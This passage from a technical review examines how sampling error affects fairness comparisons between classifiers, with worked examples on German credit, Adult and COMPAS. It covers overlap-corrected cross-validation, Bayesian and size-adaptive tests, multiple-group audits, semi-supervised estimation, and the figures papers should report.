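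*FAIR* (2020) shows how coarse the differences can be. Its table for age on German credit lists 14 models on the frontier of predictive performance and fairness. All their equal opportunity differences are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that changing one decision could move a model's difference by at least 3.3 percentage points. Three of the models are reweighed neural networks, with differences of 0, 0.100 and 0.167. Depending on which of these a reader saw, reweighing could seem to have solved the problem or to rank behind most of the other models.

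### Stable conclusions from unstable results

In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a ranking with the probability of each possible verdict. Their main experiments compare methods on accuracy and equal opportunity, using the German credit dataset with age as the sensitive attribute. They treat a difference of up to one percentage point on either measure as negligible.

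For each method, the analysis counts the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each age group. It first treats all possible rates as equally plausible, then uses the counts to update how plausible each rate is, and simulates many sets of results on that basis. The share of simulations in which one method wins is the probability that it is better.

Cross-validation needs an adjustment for overlap, which divides the counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 borrowers count as only 526. The adjustment uses a separate correlation estimate for each method and age group, because some methods are more sensitive to the training data than others.

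To check the probabilities, they ran ten-fold cross-validation 10,000 times, dividing the borrowers differently each time. One comparison was between a support vector machine using Feldman's feature adjustment and a method by Donini and co-authors, which constrains training so that average losses are similar across groups. Another was between Donini's method and a linear support vector machine with decisions postprocessed using Hardt and colleagues' method. The table shows how often each verdict occurred and the probability that the new procedure calculated for it from one typical run.

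| Comparison and its most common verdict | Share of 10,000 runs | Probability from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman or Donini: Feldman more accurate, Donini fairer | 80% | 82% |
| Postprocessing or Donini: Donini better overall | 83% | 83% |

They then picked the most misleading run for each comparison. In both runs, ordinary cross-validation favored a method that was rarely better overall. Feldman's method was better in 4% of runs, and postprocessing in 2%. The new procedure gave these wrong verdicts probabilities of 22% and 17%, and still gave the most common verdict the highest probability. Under the standard assumption of ρ = 1/K, the wrong verdict in the postprocessing comparison was the most probable, at 36% against 32% for the right one. Postprocessing was less stable than the other methods, so a correction that assumed equal stability was too small.

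The team also rechecked results that Donini and co-authors published in 2018. On Adult's official test file, an ordinary support vector machine had 84% accuracy and a 7-point gap, compared with 83% and 9 points for a fairness-constrained version. The ordinary model scored better on both measures, but the probability that it was actually better was only 54%. Another two models were equally accurate but had gaps of 5 and 14 points, and the probability that the first was better was 93%.

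On German credit, a postprocessed nonlinear model was more accurate than a postprocessed linear one (71% to 61%) and had a smaller gap (11 points to 15). It won on both measures in only 46% of the 10,000 divisions, and in another 32% it was more accurate but less fair. Applied to the published division, the new procedure gave a 78% probability that the nonlinear model wins on both measures. That estimate is too high, but it does show that the result is uncertain.

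Barrainkua and colleagues call the frequencies from the 10,000 runs the "ground truth", but every run uses the same 1,000 borrowers. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure depends less on how the data are divided, but it doesn't show that the procedure's probabilities are right for new borrowers. The researchers' way of choosing a correction has the same weakness, because they preferred the narrowest range that captured the repeated results, and a range meant for new borrowers should be wider. The procedure also models each method's counts separately, so it doesn't seem to benefit from pairing.

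### Paired tests, tests across datasets and equivalence tests

The available tests answer different questions, and a benchmark may need more than one.

| Test | Question | One observation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Do two finished models treat a group differently? | a person on whom they disagree | ignores retraining |
| Corrected t-test | Does one method do better on average on data like this? | a split, adjusted for overlap | relies on a rough value for the correlation |
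| Sign test or Wilcoxon test | Does one method tend to win on different data? | a dataset | needs many unrelated datasets |
| Equivalence test | Is the difference small enough to ignore? | a person, split or dataset | someone has to choose the margin |

The sign test counts the datasets on which each method wins, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. Both avoid the overlap problem if each dataset contains different people, but they need more datasets than most papers use. A method that wins on all of Adult, COMPAS and German credit gets a p-value of 0.25, and one that wins on five out of five gets 0.0625. FairGround's 44 datasets come from about 22 sources, so if each source counts once, a method would have to win on 17 of the 22 to get a p-value below 0.05 on the sign test.

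The researcher also has to choose the fairness metric in advance. When Chen and colleagues ranked 17 methods, the method called "learning fair representations" ranked first on the demographic parity difference and 15th on the gap in error rates.

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally fair. To test for equivalence, the researcher sets a margin, say 2 points, and concludes that the methods are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. With the 6-point standard error from the lender's 36 applicants, the interval extends 10 points either way, so even a measured difference of zero could not establish equivalence within 2 points. If two models disagree about 14% of young applicants, as in that example, establishing equivalence from a measured difference of zero would take about 940 creditworthy young applicants,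 and German credit has 110.

The result also depends on how large a difference must be to count. When Barrainkua and colleagues compared Feldman's and Donini's methods and ignored differences of up to 1 point, Feldman's was more accurate and Donini's fairer in 80% of runs. When they ignored differences of up to 2 points, this share fell to 56%, and Donini's method was better overall in 37% of runs.

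### A published ranking, rechecked

Friedler and colleagues released the metrics from all their runs, so readers can apply the overlap correction to them. *Open Source Library*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ranks four preprocessing methods on 16 tasks from ten datasets. It publishes only one score per task, which allows tests across datasets but not the overlap correction. The page does not define the score, but higher is evidently better.

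| Place | Method | Average score | Average without Adult (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation remover | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 2 | Reweighing | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | Feldman's feature adjustment | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| 4 | Learning fair representations | 0.863 | 0.862 |

Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08 across tasks, several times the gap between the best and worst methods. But most of this variation comes from some tasks being harder than others, and comparing the methods within each task removes that effect.

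The order of second and third place depends on a single task. Feldman's method scored 0.67 on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, about 0.21 below each of the other methods. Without that task, it moves from third to second, ahead of reweighing. Fourth place, held by learning fair representations, is no more certain. If each dataset counts once, that method beat Feldman's on five datasets, lost on four and tied on one.

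The correlation remover's lead over reweighing is better supported, with eight wins, one loss and a tie. Both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test give a p-value of 0.039. But four methods make six pairs, and a simple correction for six comparisons raises it to 0.23. One of the eight wins is on the German credit dataset with sex as the protected attribute, and that dataset does not reliably record sex. Without that win, the uncorrected p-value is 0.07.

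Some of the remaining wins and ties are weak evidence about fairness. All four methods have identical scores, to six decimal places, on both diabetes tasks, perhaps because every model gave everyone the same prediction. When scores are averaged by dataset, the correlation remover's largest lead over reweighing is on a set of clinical records. The scores there differ by multiples of 1/60, which suggests a test split of about 60 people and a lead of about two people.

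The scores therefore do not support the ranking, although the correlation remover is still the most plausible leader. They also do not show that the methods are equivalent. For reweighing and Feldman's method, a 90% interval for the average difference by dataset runs from −0.013 to 0.028. The two would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of nearly 0.03, which is larger than the difference in score between first and last place.

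## Which statistical methods help when test data are scarce?

A lender with only 60 creditworthy women in its test split cannot get a precise estimate of the fairness gap through better calculation alone. Better statistics can give a realistic range for a very small group and limit false alarms in an audit of many groups, but they add no information about the people in those groups. Methods that also use unlabelled people, who have a score but no recorded outcome, do add some information, but they depend on assumptions that can fail badly.

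### A test that adapts to group size

Many audits ignore sampling error and call a model unfair if the gap between groups exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a significance test that compares the rate of positive predictions in one group with the rate among everyone else. The calculation depends on the number of people compared.

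The auditor first counts the positive and negative predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates of positive predictions by its standard error and reports a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The hypothetical lender approved 130 men and refused 70, and approved 48 women and refused 52. Its approval rates were therefore 65% for men and 48% for women. The 17-point gap has a standard error of 6.0 points, so the result is 2.8 and the difference is significant.

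The lender's equal opportunity difference does not qualify for the Wald test, because the model refused only 28 of the men who repaid and 18 of the women. When any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation instead:

1. Add 1 to each of the four counts. This represents a flat prior, the assumption that all possible rates were equally plausible before anyone saw the data.
2. Draw four random shares that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with those four numbers as its parameters. Shares close to the observed ones come up most often.
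3. Calculate the gap that those four shares imply.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.
5. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

One case is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a model refuses nine of the ten people in a group and half of everyone else, and "everyone else" is so numerous that their rate is practically certain. The chance that the group's true refusal rate is below x is then

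x¹⁰ × (11 − 10x)

Suppose a model refuses nine of ten applicants. If the true refusal rate were 50%, the mid-p probability of at least nine refusals, which counts only half the chance of exactly nine, would be 6/1024, or 0.6%. That is below the 2.5% allowed on each side of a 95% interval, so the test detects a disadvantage. With eight refusals the probability is 3.3%, and the test does not detect one. The Wald interval for eight refusals is 80% ± 25 points, which excludes 50% but also extends past 100%.

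The formula fails more badly on real data. The table shows some of the team's intervals for the Adult dataset, in percentage points relative to everyone else.

| Group | People in the test split | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
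| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald interval for the two girls is about one point wide because neither got a positive prediction, and the formula gives a rate of zero no sampling error. The bootstrap gave the same narrow interval because resampling two identical results always produces two identical results.

For a group of only two people, though, the Bayesian interval depends mostly on the prior. When the team used priors based on the training data, the interval's upper end fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 4. The prior hardly mattered for the larger groups. The cutoff of 30 hardly mattered either, since any cutoff from 10 to 1,000 gave nearly the same number of detected disparities on Adult.

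The Bayesian calculation describes the uncertainty better but does not reduce it. For the 37 creditworthy young borrowers in the German credit test split, its interval for the gap is about as wide as the Wald interval, roughly 26 points from end to end.

### Steadier answers over 20 splits

Ferrara and his co-authors trained a gradient-boosted tree on 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, and compared their test with a 10-point threshold. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half the splits, but the test never detected a disparity. For a larger COMPAS group, the gap again exceeded the threshold in only some splits, but the test detected a disparity in all of them. On Adult, the test also detected a gap below the threshold in one large group.

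A test with too little data to detect anything will always give the same result, so consistent results for the small COMPAS group are weak evidence for the method. Consistent results for the larger group are better evidence. The result for one Adult group changed between splits, but the team retrained the model for each split, so some of these changes may reflect real differences between models.

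### Groups too small to test

If a model refuses nearly everyone, a small group cannot stand out by being refused. Suppose the model refuses all n members of a group. With a flat prior, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the group's approval rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

This limit shows a disadvantage only if it is lower than the approval rate of everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues call the smallest group size that makes this possible the resolution limit. When the model approves 10% of everyone else, the resolution limit is 35 people. The formula gives the other values in the table.

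| Share of everyone else refused | Smallest group that can show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |

A group of exactly the minimum size shows a disadvantage only if the model refuses every member. An average COMPAS test split has about four Native American defendants, so a classifier that flags half of all defendants could flag all four without the test detecting a disadvantage. On Adult, the model gave about 80% of people a negative prediction, so the group of 12 men over 65 in the table above is also smaller than the minimum.

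The flat prior can also make a tiny group look favoured when the model is fair. If the model approves 10% of people and a group has one member, whom it approves, the lower limit for the group's approval rate is √0.025, or 16%. That is above 10%, so the group is classed as favoured. A fair model would approve that person 10% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 10% instead of 5%. An auditor should therefore treat a "significant" advantage in a tiny group with suspicion.

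### Auditing many groups at once

COMPAS has six categories for race, three for age and two for sex. Ferrara and his co-authors tested these categories separately and in every combination, about 80 groups in all. At the 5% level, even a perfectly fair model could produce around four false alarms, and the procedure does not correct for this.

Cherian and Candès (2023) developed two methods for this problem in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. One of them, certification, bounds the gap for every group, with a stated probability that all the bounds are correct. To compute the bounds, the auditor resamples the test set with replacement, measures how far each group's gap moves, rescales these movements for group size, and records the largest. After many repetitions, the auditor uses a high percentile of the recorded values to set each group's margin, which is wider for smaller groups.

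Flagging is less strict. The auditor looks for groups whose gap exceeds some tolerance and limits the expected share of flags that are false, usually to 10%, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 10% ÷ (number of groups), the second smallest with twice that, and so on, then flags every group up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

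Suppose an audit of ten groups gives p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025 and 0.045, with the other six above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the auditor flags three groups. Testing each group separately at 5% would flag four, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by ten, would flag one.

Cherian and Candès used flagging to search the COMPAS scores for groups with a false positive rate at least five points above average. With about 50 groups, it flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants it flagged mainly the young. An audit by race alone would have missed the pattern in age. They also looked for groups in which a high-risk score was at least five points less likely than average to be followed by a new arrest. This search flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

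Flagging suits a first screening, where someone will check each flag. Certification suits an organisation that wants to claim a model works well enough for every group, because a false claim of that kind does more harm than a false alarm.

Both guarantees hold only in large samples. In simulations of certification with a 90% target, all the bounds were correct 84% of the time with 100 people, 86% with 400 and about 90% with 800 or more. Certification on a test split the size of German credit's would therefore give slightly too many false assurances. It would also miss many qualifying groups. In a related simulation, the procedure certified only 41% of them with 400 people and 71% with 1,600.

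### Ratios and permutation tests

*Confidence intervals for testing disparate impact in fair learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives large-sample confidence intervals for the disparate impact ratio. Ferrara and colleagues reach equivalent results by measuring how much the ratio changes when each of the four underlying shares changes slightly. For the lender's ratio of 0.74, this gives a standard error of 0.086 and an interval from 0.57 to 0.91. The interval calculated earlier from logarithms, 0.59 to 0.93, differs a little because the two approximations agree only in large samples.

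These intervals suit a ratio-based legal standard such as the four-fifths rule if both groups are large and neither approval rate is close to zero. With the same rates and mix of men and women, the lender would need well over 2,000 borrowers for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

A permutation test works without a large-sample formula. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) applied it to fairness in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. If group membership is unrelated to a model's mistakes, randomly reassigning the group labels should often produce a gap between groups as large as the observed one.

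In the Ricci test split, about five Black or Hispanic firefighters and 14 white ones passed the exam. If a model misses two of the five and none of the 14, the groups' true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points. Two misses can fall among the 19 people in 171 ways, and in ten of these both are in the group of five. Every other arrangement gives a gap below 15 points. The p-value is therefore 10/171, or 0.058, so even a 40-point gap is not significant at the 0.05 level. If the model missed three of the five and nobody else, the p-value would be 0.01.

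A permutation test works well for comparing a simple rate between two small groups. For an equal opportunity difference, the auditor should shuffle group labels only among people whose true label is positive. For other quantities, such as an average score, the test can produce too many false alarms if the groups differ in spread. Dividing each gap by its standard error reduces that problem. The test gives only a p-value, so the reader still needs a confidence interval to see how large the gap could be.

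### Using people without labels

Labels can be hard to obtain. A lender has to wait years to learn who repays, and a hospital may need several doctors to review one record, but both can score everyone with a model immediately. Ji and colleagues use a small labelled sample to learn how scores relate to labels in each group, then apply that relationship to the unlabelled people.

The first step is calibration, which converts a score s into an estimate of the person's actual chance of having a positive label:

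1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c − a × ln s + b × ln(1 − s)))

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score stays the same. Changing c to −0.5 lowers a score of 0.70 to 0.59. Each group has its own a, b and c, but the model treats the groups' values as related, so the estimates for a group with few labels depend partly on the other group's data.

Suppose four unlabelled women have calibrated chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 of repaying, and the lender's model approves the first two. The expected number who repay is 2.2 among all four and 1.7 among the two approved, so the estimated true positive rate is 1.7/2.2, or 77%. The full method also includes the labelled people, and repeats the calculation for many plausible values of a, b and c to produce an interval.

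The table compares the average errors given earlier for the true positive rate gap with the errors when unlabelled people are added. Both sets of errors are for a small neural network and 200 labelled people.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Labelled people only | Labelled and unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Bank, age | 16.8 points | 4.8 points |
| COMPAS, violent rearrest, sex | 14.9 points | 2.9 points |
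| COMPAS, rearrest, sex | 10.0 points | 1.9 points |
| German credit, age | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

Calibration reduced the error by 70–80% on the first four datasets. The error fell less on German credit, partly because 200 labels already covered most of its test split. Results were less consistent for naive Bayes. Its error on Adult fell only from 15.0 points to 11.5, and its error for the false positive gap between men and women on COMPAS rose slightly.

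The unlabelled people were the rest of each test split, with their labels hidden. A benchmark on the German credit data already has every label, so the method cannot improve its estimates unless someone finds more borrowers from the same bank. The method is more useful to an organisation with thousands of scored cases and a few hundred known outcomes.

### When the calibration model is wrong

If the calibration formula has the wrong shape for a group, adding unlabelled data will not correct the error. Ji and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the estimated gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. Calibration errors of three and four points could therefore shift the estimated gap by up to seven points. They also noticed that their intervals tended to become too narrow as the number of labels grew.

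In one simulation in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025), the scores did not fit the assumed shape, and the method considerably underestimated the gap. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels, but less than 40% of the time with 1,000.

Adding labels reduced the intervals' coverage because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same. A bias of 1.4 standard errors reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 70%. Going from 400 to 1,000 labels shrinks the standard error by a factor of 1.6, so the same bias equals 2.3 standard errors and coverage falls to about 37%.

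Their own method estimates the missing labels with a more flexible curve and includes the model's decision as a predictor. In the labelled data, the estimated number of positive labels then matches the actual number among approved people and among refused people. This keeps the estimated true positive rate correct in large samples even if the curve has the wrong shape.

Gao and Gronsbell found smaller gains than those in the table above when they audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. The variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients fell by at least 43.5%, which makes the intervals about a quarter narrower. The datasets differ, but methods that rely on weaker assumptions usually gain less from unlabelled data.

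The robust version still requires the labelled people to be a random sample of everyone. Lenders rarely have such a sample, because they can't observe whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Weighting can correct for some uneven labelling, but not if nobody with a low score has a label.

### The cost of demanding significance

A significance test assumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, and unfairness is harder to show for a small group. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) call this the optimist's approach in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. The pessimist assumes that the model is unfair and accepts it only if the data show that it performs well enough for every group.

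Suppose a model must be right about at least 70% of the people in each group, and it passes if the upper limit of the confidence interval for its accuracy reaches 70%. For a group of 1,000 with 67% accuracy, the upper limit is 69%, so the model fails. For a group of ten with 50% accuracy, the upper limit is 76%, so the model passes and the test does not protect the smaller group, even though its predictions are worse.

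Himmelreich and his co-authors argue that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, especially those that already face discrimination. They think the optimist's approach formally meets this condition because it applies the same 70% standard to everyone. But they object that it gives developers who suspect a problem an incentive to avoid finding it by not collecting more data. In tests on 18 datasets, the optimist's measure generally rose as they added data, so the incentive did not appear in practice. However, the models also improved with more data, and the researchers calculated accuracy partly on people in the training data.

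A rule by Kearns and colleagues multiplies the gap between each group's error rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. If the limit on this product is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member.

The pessimist's approach protects small groups but can make approval almost impossible. With a flat prior, a model that is right about nine people out of ten has a lower limit of 64%, which fails the 70% standard. To pass, it would have to be right about all ten. In the German credit data, one group of two young men reduced the pessimist's measure for the whole model to 12%.

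Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic approach may be the better choice when using the model carries serious risks. That seems right for a sentencing tool. For groups of two or ten, though, the sensible response to either result is to collect more data or look at the individual cases.

### A gap that nobody detects may still exist

Suppose a model approves 85% of creditworthy older borrowers and 75% of creditworthy younger ones. On a German credit test split, the measured gap has a standard error of 7.6 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect this ten-point gap only about one time in four. When the test misses the gap, a paper can correctly report "no significant difference", but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has no gap.

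Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the sizes below the resolution limit a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject fairness. Results for small groups well above the limit also need caution, because most tests on them can detect only very large gaps. To claim that a gap is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test, like those used to compare methods.

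Bayesian methods can instead estimate the probability that the gap between groups is below some tolerance. For the Bank dataset, Ji and colleagues calculated an 87% probability that a model's accuracy for younger and older clients differed by less than two percentage points. They used only 20 labelled clients plus the unlabelled ones, so the figure is only as reliable as the calibration of the model's scores.

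### Errors that better statistics leave in place

An interval describes the quantity recorded in the data, which may not be the quantity of interest. Gao and Gronsbell cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that helped allocate extra care to millions of American patients by predicting healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to treatment, so the algorithm selected too few of them. An audit that used cost as the label could have found accurate predictions for both groups, with a very narrow interval, and missed the problem. Arrest labels in COMPAS have a similar weakness.

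Confidence intervals don't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The German credit dataset, for example, oversamples bad loans, so even a perfect interval computed from it would describe a different mix of borrowers from the bank's.

The intervals also usually apply to one fixed model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes the methods of Cherian and Candès and of Gao and Gronsbell as inference for fixed models. A developer who retrains the model needs a new audit, and a researcher who picked the fairest of 20 models on the test split cannot use an ordinary interval for that model.

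### Figures that a paper should report

A reader can check most claims about a fairness gap if the paper reports the following:

- **Counts for each group.** Four numbers per group are enough: how many people with a positive label the model approved and refused, and the same for those with a negative label. Anyone can then calculate the rates, the gaps and an interval for each.
- **The signed gap and its 95% interval.** The paper should name the formula for the metric, the order of subtraction and the method used for the interval, especially if any count is below 30.
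- **The smallest gap the test could reliably detect.** For an 80% chance of detection, this is about 2.8 standard errors. The lender's equal opportunity test could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points.
- **The number of splits and seeds.** Readers also need the sizes of the training and test sets and the spread of the results, to correct for the overlap between splits.
- **Disagreements between methods.** For each group and label, this means the number of people whom only the first method approved and the number whom only the second did.
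- **Everything the researchers tested.** This includes the groups, metrics and settings that produced nothing interesting, and any correction for multiple tests.
- **The origin of the data and labels.** A paper should state the version of the file, the rows removed, the way groups were merged, and any known errors in the label or the sample.
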